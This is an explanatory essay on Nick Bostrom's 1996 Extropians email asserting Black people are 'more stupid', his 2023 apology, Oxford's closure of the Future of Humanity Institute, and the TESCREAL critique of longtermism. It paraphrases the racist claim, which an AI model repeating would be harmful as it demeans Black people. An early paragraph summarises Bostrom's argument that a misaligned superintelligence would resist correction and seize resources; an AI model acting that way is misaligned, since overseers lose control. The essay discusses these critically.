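# Nick Bostrom's 1996 Email, the Closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Credibility of Longtermist Work on AI Risk

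## The 1996 email, the 2023 apology and the reactions to them

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and led it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. He is best known for his work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In January 2023 he published a 1996 email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and written out a racial slur, and he apologised for it. Oxford opened an investigation, people who had taken up his ideas argued over how to respond, and critics have cited the email ever since as evidence against those ideas.

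This episode involves three movements. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism, which developed largely within EA, is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. People closely associate Bostrom with it, as the headline of Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) shows. Transhumanism is older than both. Its adherents believe that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human abilities and lifespans. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom presented it as a rejection of the assumption that human nature stays constant.

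Bostrom's argument about AI, set out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), runs roughly as follows. Machines could come to exceed human minds in nearly every field, perhaps quickly if they can improve their own design. Great intelligence does not guarantee good aims, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a trivial one. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources would be useful to it whatever that goal was. A system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take things that people need to live, and if it had already outstripped everyone else, nobody could stop it. Bostrom concludes that people should work out how to give such a system the right goals before they build it.

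Whether an old email can damage the credibility of this work depends on what "credibility" means. It can mean soundness, which is whether an argument holds. It can mean trust, which is whether a person's judgement can be relied on, and this matters most when outsiders cannot check the argument themselves. It can also mean standing, which is how universities, funders and the public regard an institution. An institution can have one without another, since a university may lose patience with an institute whose arguments are sound.

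### What Bostrom wrote in 1996

The Extropians were a transhumanist group of the 1990s. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the Observer, portrayed them as libertarians who hoped to live for ever, travel through space and time, and privatise the oceans and the air. The group ran an unmoderated mailing list, and Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, sometimes posted to it.

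In August 1996, members of the list were arguing about manners. Some had complained about a provocative post that another member, David Musick, had made on an outside discussion board. In *Re: My offensive post to the Thread in BrainTennis*, Musick (1996) replied that he had meant to offend people, get them excited and then follow up with gentler posts. A day later, in *Offending People's Minds*, he added that he opposed insulting anyone personally but favoured stating unfamiliar ideas with "no sugar coating".

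Bostrom's email, *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996), was a reply to this. He wrote that he had always liked blunt statements, and liked them more the more repugnant they were, so long as they were logically correct. His example was a sentence calling Black people "more stupid" than white people, which he said he liked and thought true. He meant that, going by what he had read, Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and that IQ corresponds closely to what people ordinarily call smart and stupid. He allowed that he might have the facts wrong, and he denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as plain hatred, which he expressed in a second sentence, the one with the slur. He drew the tactical lesson that such bluntness would please the list but might work badly on outsiders, and that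 anyone who practised it should expect some personal damage.

So Bostrom offered the slur as a rendering of what other people would hear. The first sentence he asserted in his own voice.

Later commentary on the email often conflated two claims. Bostrom asserted a difference in average IQ, which is a claim about test scores, and average scores can differ because of schooling, nutrition, illness or the design of the test. He wrote nothing about genes. The second claim is that groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons, which its proponents call human biodiversity and its critics call race science. Émile Torres, the philosopher who found the email, wrote in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023) that the genetic view is "exactly the view" Bostrom expressed. This is an understandable misreading, because someone who sees the word "stupid" with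 no mention of schools or poverty will naturally take it as a claim about innate ability. In 2018 the American Society of Human Genetics declared that genetics does not divide humans into biologically distinct races, and that any attempt to rank populations by their genetics rests on a fundamental misunderstanding of the field. The society was writing about racial supremacy in general and did not discuss IQ tests, but its statement is very hard to reconcile with a genetic version of Bostrom's claim.

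Two members objected at once. The archive dates the email to 24 August, but the first reply is stamped the afternoon of the 23rd, so the clock on Bostrom's computer was probably a day fast. In that reply, Sarah Marr (1996) argued that nobody can be objective with a word as loaded as "stupid", and worried about collateral damage to Extropianism. Fred Moulton (1996) wrote that night that the sentence was a poor example of a truth, and suggested that people who want to practise telling offensive truths choose ones about themselves.

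Bostrom defended his email. About two days after sending it, he wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language" because other people had contaminated it with emotion. In another post that day, which Marr quotes, he suggested that an educator might hope to teach people the difference between his two example sentences. By the 30th, in a passage that Eric Watt Forste (1996) quotes, he was asking whether a critic had perhaps taken him to mean all Black people.

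### How the email came to light

Torres had been a longtermist until about 2019 and had since become one of the movement's fiercest critics. In 2022, while working on articles about longtermism and eugenics, Torres came across the email and wondered whether it was genuine. According to the account in Truthdig, Torres wrote to everyone who had taken part in the thread, and one of them confirmed that Bostrom had written the email. Torres also wrote to Anders Sandberg, a longtime Bostrom collaborator whom Torres knew from conferences. Sandberg replied that the email was probably authentic and then apparently warned Bostrom.

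Bostrom posted *Apology for an Old Email* on his website, dated 9 January 2023, before anyone else publicized the email. He explained that he had "caught wind" of somebody digging through the archive. Most people learned of the apology when Sandberg linked to it on Twitter on 11 January, which is probably why some accounts date the affair to the 9th and others to the 11th.

Sandberg also defended Bostrom, writing that the email did not match the man he had known for 25 years and that it had become much more offensive as the culture changed. People who had been students in Britain in the mid-1990s replied that it would have been shocking then too. The archive mostly supports them, since Marr and Moulton objected within a day, on a list that prized bluntness, though they complained more about the wording and the choice of example than about the factual claim. The list was also less of a haven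 for open racism than Torres suggests by quoting a member's wish for "the separation of the white and black races". The line was in the email signature of den Otter (1999), who credited it to a speech by Abraham Lincoln, and another member, Damien Broderick, still denounced it as evil trolling.

### The apology, part by part

Bostrom begins the apology by describing the mailing list and his fear that someone will use the worst of it in "smear campaigns". He then reproduces the email with the slur intact and repudiates it "completely". He writes that the email does not represent his views "then or now", that the slur was repulsive, and that he apologised for the email within 24 hours of sending it in 1996.

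Torres saw the apology as public relations. Torres thinks a person apologising must understand the wrong, feel remorse for it, and take steps to put it right. In Torres's view, Bostrom showed almost no sign of understanding the wrong, and because he never denounced the claim about intelligence, it is hard to avoid concluding that he still believes it. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* (2023) also pointed out that he had not explicitly apologised for the substance of the remarks on IQ. The defence is that Bostrom rejected the whole email "utterly", which ought to cover its central sentence, so he had no need to go through it claim by claim.

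Torres's inference seems too strong. Bostrom says the email does not represent his views, which on its face is a denial that he holds them. But he singles out only the slur as wrong, and a reader cannot tell whether he now thinks the claim about average IQ was false, unkind, or just stupidly worded. The weakest part of his denial is "then or now". In 1996 he wrote that he thought the sentence was true, and two days later he was still defending his use of it. That is compatible with a prompt apology for the slur, but hard to reconcile with the claim that the email misrepresented what he believed at the time. The record gives more support to "now". Greg Burch (2001) posted a draft answer for an Extropian FAQ, written with input from Bostrom, which declared Extropianism fundamentally opposed to racism.

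Bostrom then gives what he calls his actual views. He considers it very unjust that some people get worse schooling, food and medical care than others and do worse in life as a result, and he writes that the effects include "sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He says he has given many thousands of pounds to charities that work on this, including GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. Critics thought he was changing the subject to his own generosity. Torres recalls a Swedish professor who believed Black people were genetically less intelligent and took this as the reason to send them aid, so donations prove little about what a donor thinks. That objection is fair, but this is still the best passage in the apology because it supplies what the email lacked, an account of how deprivation can hold down people's abilities. His choice of charities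 fits that account, since iodine deficiency impairs children's brain development.

In the apology, Bostrom then asks whether genes contribute to differences between groups and declines to answer. He says that it is not his area of expertise, that he has no particular interest in it, and that he would leave it to people who know more. This passage caused more trouble than any other. Many readers thought he had reopened the worst interpretation of the racist remark he was apologising for, and had done so unprompted, since the email did not mention genes.

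Bostrom's defenders admired this answer. In the post *I support Bostrom* (2023), a Forum user who writes as Cinera called the email distasteful but was relieved that Bostrom had not given a more acceptable but less honest answer. The argument is that if he really did not know, saying so was the only honest course, and that a movement whose thinkers adjust what they say to please the public will reason badly.

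The strength of this defence depends partly on whether experts are in fact divided. In the comments on the Centre for Effective Altruism's condemnation, one user cited a survey in which 84% of intelligence researchers took the gaps to be at least partly genetic. Another, Muireall, pointed out that of 1,345 people invited, 265 had responded and only 86, about one in sixteen of those invited, had answered the question about Black and white Americans. Such a sample is weak evidence of what the field believes. The honesty defence therefore works for Bostrom's report of his own ignorance, which nobody has shown to be false, but it works less well for his decision to publish that report. He could have left the question out, or added that geneticists reject the ranking of populations, without saying anything he did not believe.

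The last part of the apology concerns eugenics. On whether he supports it, Bostrom writes, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He condemns the atrocities committed in its name, then explains that academic bioethicists also use the word much more broadly, for instance for the genetic screening of embryos during fertility treatment, which is legal in Britain and the United States. He favours wide parental choice in such matters, including some enhancements, and lists several of his own publications. Bioethicists do distinguish coercive eugenics, in which the state controls who may have children in order to improve a population's heredity, from liberal eugenics, in which parents choose genetic traits of their children without state direction. But the passage baffled people, because the email had not mentioned eugenics. Torres's explanation, which is probably right, is that Bostrom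 was answering articles Torres had not yet published. A reply to a charge of eugenics may have been worth writing, but in an apology to Black readers it looked as if Bostrom was defending his own academic work.

### Oxford's response

Within days, a university spokesperson told The Daily Beast and the student newspaper Cherwell that Oxford was investigating and that it condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible" (Cherwell, *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, 2023). On 13 January the Faculty of Philosophy said in its own statement that it does not moderate its members' opinions because it is committed to academic freedom, but that its board rejected the views in the email and the apology, as well as the language of the original email.

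Among the Black students who spoke to Cherwell, Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year student of philosophy, politics and economics, said that the news had tainted her time at Oxford. Deborah Ogunnoiki, who was studying classics and philosophy, found it terrifying that someone who might have taught her would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent, and felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. These reactions bear on trust in a practical way, because students have to rely on the people who teach and mark them.

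Oxford reached its finding on 10 August 2023. The investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that they thought his apology was sincere. The public text of the finding is an excerpt that Bostrom, an interested party, added to the end of his apology. The excerpt contains an ellipsis and gives neither the evidence nor the reasoning, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the inquiry was or whether the investigators also criticised him. The finding counts against Torres's conclusion about what Bostrom privately believes, because the investigators had dealt with him directly over seven months and concluded the opposite. It does not make the email any better or settle whether it was wise for the head of an institute to publish the apology.

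### Effective altruists divide

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports and coordinates the movement, responded on 12 January with a single paragraph. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Shakeel Hashim, 2023) affirmed the "core belief that all people count equally" and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected to nearly all of CEA's statement. He complained that it linked to neither the email nor the apology and did not make clear which it was condemning, though he and many others found parts of the apology reasonable. He added that organisations do not have beliefs, so individuals should speak for themselves. His main objection was that equal worth is not a core belief of effective altruism. Health economists who count years of healthy life give more weight to saving the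 young than the old, and most people care more about a human than an ape. Habryka weighs people about equally because, as far as he can tell, they are much alike in the respects that matter. He argued that if populations did differ greatly in those respects, effective altruists would have no deeper principle for avoiding uncomfortable conclusions, and that CEA was wrong to offer reassurance as though they had one.

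A commenter named Amber Dawn gave the better answer. She wrote that counting people equally means treating one person's wellbeing as mattering no more than another's. Health economics gives the young priority because they stand to lose more, just as a donor can favour the poor without thinking that the rich matter less. On this reading, a difference in IQ, whatever its size or cause, doesn't change how much a person's suffering counts. Habryka's worry then applies only to beings that differ in their capacity for happiness or suffering, and he expected such differences among humans to be small and not to line up with racist ideas. Readers of the thread gave his comment 177 points and hers 187.

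Hashim apologised eight days later. He had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and now thought that posting it to the community in that form was a mistake. He said that it was aimed at the original email and that the principle he meant was the one Amber Dawn described. Other readers had complained that CEA left out the email's age and Bostrom's first apology, but at least one, who described herself as a relative outsider to the movement, was relieved that an institution had spoken at all.

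The most popular response was *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* by Habiba Banu (2023), a member of the movement. Banu thought the email was as offensive in the 1990s as it is now. She called the apology defensive and cowardly for dwelling on how old the email was, what others had posted and who might smear Bostrom. Her deeper complaint, about his judgement, was that anyone who discusses race and intelligence without the history of forced sterilisation and pseudo-science behind the subject will probably miss something important and get the answer badly wrong. She found it reasonable to mistrust a man who thinks about the future of humanity and had missed this. Her argument about trust is stronger than the claim that Bostrom is secretly a racist, because it doesn't require guessing his private beliefs.

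Banu's post has 231 points on the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page, which collects posts on the affair. Cinera's defence has 156, a post on whether effective altruists understand how to apologise has 151, and CEA's statement has 12. One writer's argument that criticising Bostrom stifles honest discussion has minus 2. Active users therefore preferred the leading criticism to the leading defence, but the defence also had considerable support. The scores do not measure opinion across the movement, because they reflect only people who cared enough to vote, and that January the Forum's moderators reported an influx of new accounts created to vote and comment.

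In March 2023 an anonymous writer on the Forum called for Bostrom to step down as director of FHI but stay on as a researcher. The writer thought the views in the apology disqualified him as director, but gave at least as much weight to doubts about his competence. The writer argued that Bostrom, as head of a prominent centre in a contested field, had published a statement on race apparently without showing it to a colleague or communications professional who would have caught the problems, and had made relations harder with the university, staff, funders and collaborators the centre needed. The Forum post has 97 points. Bostrom remained director until the institute closed.

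## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, and where its work went

FHI was already in decline when Bostrom published his apology. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it at Oxford, had stopped it from hiring staff and raising money more than two years earlier. Most of the damage came from a long quarrel between FHI and the faculty. Bostrom's racist email may have mattered near the end, but it does not explain the closure by itself because the restrictions came before the apology.

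### Growth, freeze and closure

In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part paid for a few researchers at FHI for three years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in his final report on the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that in the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and because they depended on academic funders, they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and five books.

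The success of *Superintelligence* changed FHI's finances. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns and visitors. But much of the £13.3 million went unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had too few administrators to process new hires and then stopped hiring for FHI.

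| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | The AI governance team, FHI's largest, left Oxford |
| June 2022 | Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, left; FHI was back to its 2017 staff numbers |
| Late 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed |
| January 2023 | The email came to light and Oxford suspended Bostrom |
| August 2023 | Oxford cleared Bostrom and he returned to work |
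| Late 2023 | The faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closed |

Most of the decline followed from the hiring freeze. FHI employed people on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to only about 30% of them, so it needed a steady supply of recruits. The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but FHI still lost most of its staff through ordinary turnover. To close the institute, the faculty only had to let the last contracts run out. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer.

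### The quarrel with the faculty

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation". In his best-known example, an FHI administrator had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could spend a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved.

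The journalist Tom Ough describes a more serious case in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a Covid forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to warn the whole world about a second. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle FHI, and Bostrom told him that the new rules were there "to throw sand into the gears".

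These stories are good evidence that Oxford was slow, but weaker evidence of why. The faculty's chair declined to talk to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with its standard statement, so the case for deliberate obstruction rests on the accounts of people who lost the dispute. They are probably right that the faculty wanted to contain FHI. A shortage of money during the pandemic might well explain a hiring freeze, but it would be no obvious reason to stop an institute from raising its own funds.

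The faculty's reasons for wanting this are less clear, and some of FHI's own people think the institute brought much of it on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run FHI in the early 2010s, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the man monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process. Many of the later irritations were minor. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

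In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter, which Ough has read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who communicated little with his staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with Oxford. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks that this "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter can't have caused the freeze, which had already begun, but the habits Cotton-Barratt described also predated the letter.

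Sandberg concedes much of this in a section on FHI's failures. He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics, made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about paperwork because they come from people who admired Bostrom and had reason to blame Oxford.

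They also bear on trust in Bostrom. He showed poor judgement as the head of an institute by neglecting his hosts for years, and anyone considering him to run another should take that into account. It is much weaker evidence about how well he reasons about machines. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who became a critic, made a similar distinction when she told Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, that stubbornness may suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political setting.

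### Why the trouble grew with success

FHI had been difficult to work with since at least 2011, and Oxford had been slow for much longer, but they tolerated each other until about 2018. Their bad behaviour therefore doesn't quite explain the timing. By then, FHI had grown and become more independent of academic funders.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". When FHI was short of money, it had to produce some of those papers to survive. Open Philanthropy's money came with few conditions, so researchers could stop doing work mainly to pay the bills. The grants also made FHI larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its hires were not philosophers. Sandberg's personal post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) compares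 Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

The strain between FHI and Oxford was visible before the freeze. In 2019 FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on threats to the institute's existence, and one of them later told Ough that many had suggested some version of administrative trouble with Oxford. Somebody also suggested that too much of FHI's research was ending up in private documents that nobody else would read. A faculty that valued journal papers would not count those documents.

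The closure should not be treated as a verdict on FHI's research, whose quality was disputed. One commenter on the EA Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* (2024) sympathised with Oxford, arguing that FHI had blurred the line between inquiry and activism and citing a paper that proposed a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists often publish policy proposals, many far more controversial. The reply is right about that paper, but there were also doubts inside FHI about the quality of its work. Cremer told Ough that a good part of it was poor and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risks, thought that FHI had backed up its fame with significant research.

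The faculty has not published an assessment of FHI's research. An Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, which is some evidence of its standing among them. But a low opinion reported secondhand is not an argument against anything FHI wrote about AI, and the closure does not change whether that work is sound.

### What the email and FTX added

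Much of the press coverage presented the closure differently. The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024) described it as a further blow to movements already damaged by scandal. One scandal involved FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among the many people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to longtermist causes. A few months later FTX collapsed, and its customers learned that he had swindled them.

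Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, which began about two years before FTX failed and even longer before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had taken part in a review of FHI's place within Oxford just before the email controversy, described its relationship with the university as "already highly dysfunctional".

The email could still have hastened the closure. While Oxford investigated Bostrom, it forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that the university would not discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. Around the same time, senior staff were looking for a way out. They considered appointing a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom directed research, joining one of Oxford's colleges,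 moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. All of these options would have required negotiation, and for about seven months Bostrom, the person entitled to negotiate, could not do so. Within a few months of his return, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts.

The affair also gave the faculty another reason not to fight for FHI. The faculty's board had already publicly distanced itself from Bostrom, and an FHI alumnus told Ough that the controversy had further damaged the institute's reputation. This probably affected people who already found FHI a nuisance.

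Bostrom says, according to Ough, that Oxford told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email had played a part, he says, the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. Its public statement, which the Oxford Times printed, gives no specific reason and refers only to regular reviews of "the best structures for conducting our academic research".

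This denial carries some weight, but not much. It comes through Bostrom, who has an interest in it, and the university had just cleared him, so it would have found it awkward to close his institute over the same email. The stated reason, a shortage of administrators, is also odd. It fits FHI's years of rapid growth, and Sandberg himself complains of such a shortage, but by late 2023 FHI had lost most of its people, so what remained should have been much easier to run. Probably the faculty no longer wanted the work of rebuilding it, and the email made that decision easier. At a pub gathering afterwards, Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* at FHI, called the closure "overdetermined", which seems about right.

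### The Global Priorities Institute

Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another institute in the same faculty, helps test these explanations. GPI opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and much of its work was on longtermism. It employed William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and shared a building with FHI from 2021. Open Philanthropy funded both institutes. It gave GPI £2.065 million during FHI's freeze and a further £2.395 million after February 2023, some of it through Oxford University.

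This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Oxford had turned against longtermism or its donors. GPI differed in that it worked in ways familiar to a philosophy faculty. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, its director Eva Vivalt credits her predecessor Hilary Greaves with building a community of academics in philosophy and economics. GPI's researchers published in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and its economics trainees went on to places like Stanford and MIT. Its researchers also disagreed with each other in print. MacAskill and Greaves wrote the best-known defence of strong longtermism there, and their colleague David Thorstad wrote "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk".

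GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. It had lasted seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure. For a while, GPI had seemed to show that FHI could have survived if it had been more tactful and published more journal articles, and Ough still described GPI as a survivor in 2025.

The comparison is still some evidence against the view that the faculty imposed the freeze because it objected to FHI's subject or funder, since it tolerated GPI's subject and funder in the same years. But now that GPI has closed too, the comparison no longer supports the advice that a conventional academic style will secure a lasting place at Oxford. No reason has been given for GPI's closure, which could have been due to the university, its funding or its staff's own plans, so it would be rash to count it as a second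 expulsion.

### Where the people and the work went

The largest part of FHI was the first to leave. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, had started a programme there in 2017 on how governments and companies should manage AI. In 2021 it became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape the faculty's restrictions, as Sandberg explains. This was more than a year before either scandal, so the scandals cannot be why FHI's work began to move out of the university.

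Others followed once FHI closed. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center in Stockholm, which studies the long-term future. Ord went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, another of James Martin's foundations within the university. Ough reports that by 2025 Ord was also at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is in Oxford but has no tie to the university. It also employs MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Ord's former assistant at FHI. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

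Bostrom told The Guardian that he resigned from Oxford after the closure. His website then listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what life might be like if superintelligence goes well, though he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking about the risks. He said he had had enough of academia. He now prefers shorter projects to books, which take years, because he expects very capable AI soon.

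Many alumni had left for AI companies long before this. Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, and later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Ough puts the number of alumni in leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies at "dozens". That figure is imprecise, but even a low estimate would mean that a centre with about 40 staff at its peak had an unusual influence on the field.

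Universities still study the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) listed four centres that FHI had helped to inspire, among them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director. At least one of the four, GPI, has since closed. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy announced a Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Its staff were all new and, judging by Ough's description, had much more respect for classical philosophy than FHI's.

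FHI lost its standing at Oxford, but the subject it studied kept some. Most of its best-known people continued their work elsewhere, usually in places that could hire faster than a university. In leaving, they gave up an Oxford affiliation, which had given outsiders who could not assess the arguments some reason to think that independent scholars had examined them. A nonprofit that depends on sympathetic donors offers less of that assurance, and so does a company that sells the technology whose risks its researchers are supposed to study.

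## The charge that longtermism has eugenic roots

Bostrom's racist email, which he wrote as a graduate student, is weak evidence about anyone else. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups, think it matters because it fits a pattern. They argue that the movements Bostrom helped to build descend from eugenics and have kept many of its attitudes. Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids" in Truthdig in January 2023, and the two published their full case, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal First Monday in April 2024.

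TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring a sudden break in human history. Cosmists want people to merge with their technology and spread through the universe. The rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, who try to reason better and often worry about AI. Gebru and Torres want to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their argument has four premises:

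1. Transhumanism grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, through figures such as the biologist Julian Huxley.
2. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism, or overlap with it in people, money and ideas.
3. These movements keep eugenic aims and attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.
4. The pursuit of AGI carries those aims and attitudes on.

DAIR, Gebru's research institute, concludes on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the push for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

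Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of their paper. The first began with Charles Darwin's cousin Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging people with prized traits to have more children and preventing people they considered unfit from having any. California alone sterilised about 20,000 people, according to Torres's *Longtermism and Eugenics* in Truthdig. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Supporters of this wave speak of personal choice. Gebru and Torres treat the TESCREAL movements as examples of the second wave, which is close to what bioethicists call liberal eugenics. So they are not accusing longtermists of wanting to sterilise anyone, but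 they do claim that the prejudices of the first wave survive in the second.

### Huxley and the origins of transhumanism

The link between transhumanism and eugenics is real. In 1957 Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity", and he called this belief transhumanism. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom quotes Huxley in his own history of the movement, so critics did not have to search for the connection.

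Huxley fits the racial part of the charge less well. Torres acknowledges in Truthdig that, after seeing the rise of Nazism, Huxley came to believe eugenicists should reject racism. His essay also predates the Extropy Institute, founded in 1988, by about thirty years, and the Extropians took at least as much from science fiction and libertarian economics as from Huxley.

James Hughes, a sociologist, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the genealogy in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes runs an institute that he and Bostrom co-founded, so he is not neutral. The two want to revive a left-wing futurism with precedents in the 1920s, when the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who both became Marxists, imagined babies growing outside the womb and people replacing their bodies with machines. But Haldane's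 future also included selective breeding. Eugenics was popular across the political spectrum at the time, so a left-wing ancestry complicates the history but does not remove eugenics from it.

### One movement or several

Hughes and Sennesh also object that critics reason like conspiracy theorists when they treat a set of quarrelling groups as a single movement with a cabal of rich men behind it. They were still disputing the acronym two years later on the podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

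Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory seems unfair, because they rely on published writings, known affiliations and recorded donations, and movements can share people without anyone plotting. Bostrom posted to the Extropians' list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and became a leading longtermist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute with more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and later started LessWrong. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic digest of their paper, lists many more connections. Cosmism is the only ideology in the group whose inclusion seems weakly supported.

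In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan makes the better objection that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan grants that the label picks out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share and often fail to notice, but these don't amount to a shared creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, yet both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that human minds are nothing special. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both accept liberal democracy.

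Brennan is right about this, so although the careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky are good evidence that the movements share leaders, they are poor evidence of what ordinary members believe and no evidence that one movement grew out of another.

Effective altruism fits the genealogy particularly badly. Torres's own primer in Truthdig traces it to Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer argued that if you would ruin your shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give up the price of the shoes to save a child starving far away. In the 2000s MacAskill and Ord began asking which charities saved the most lives for the money. Neither Singer's argument nor the question about charities involves transhumanism or an interest in heredity.

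Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who taught Ord, is a second such ancestor of longtermism. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion. This is recognisably the longtermist argument, and it applies even if humans stay as they are and never leave the planet.

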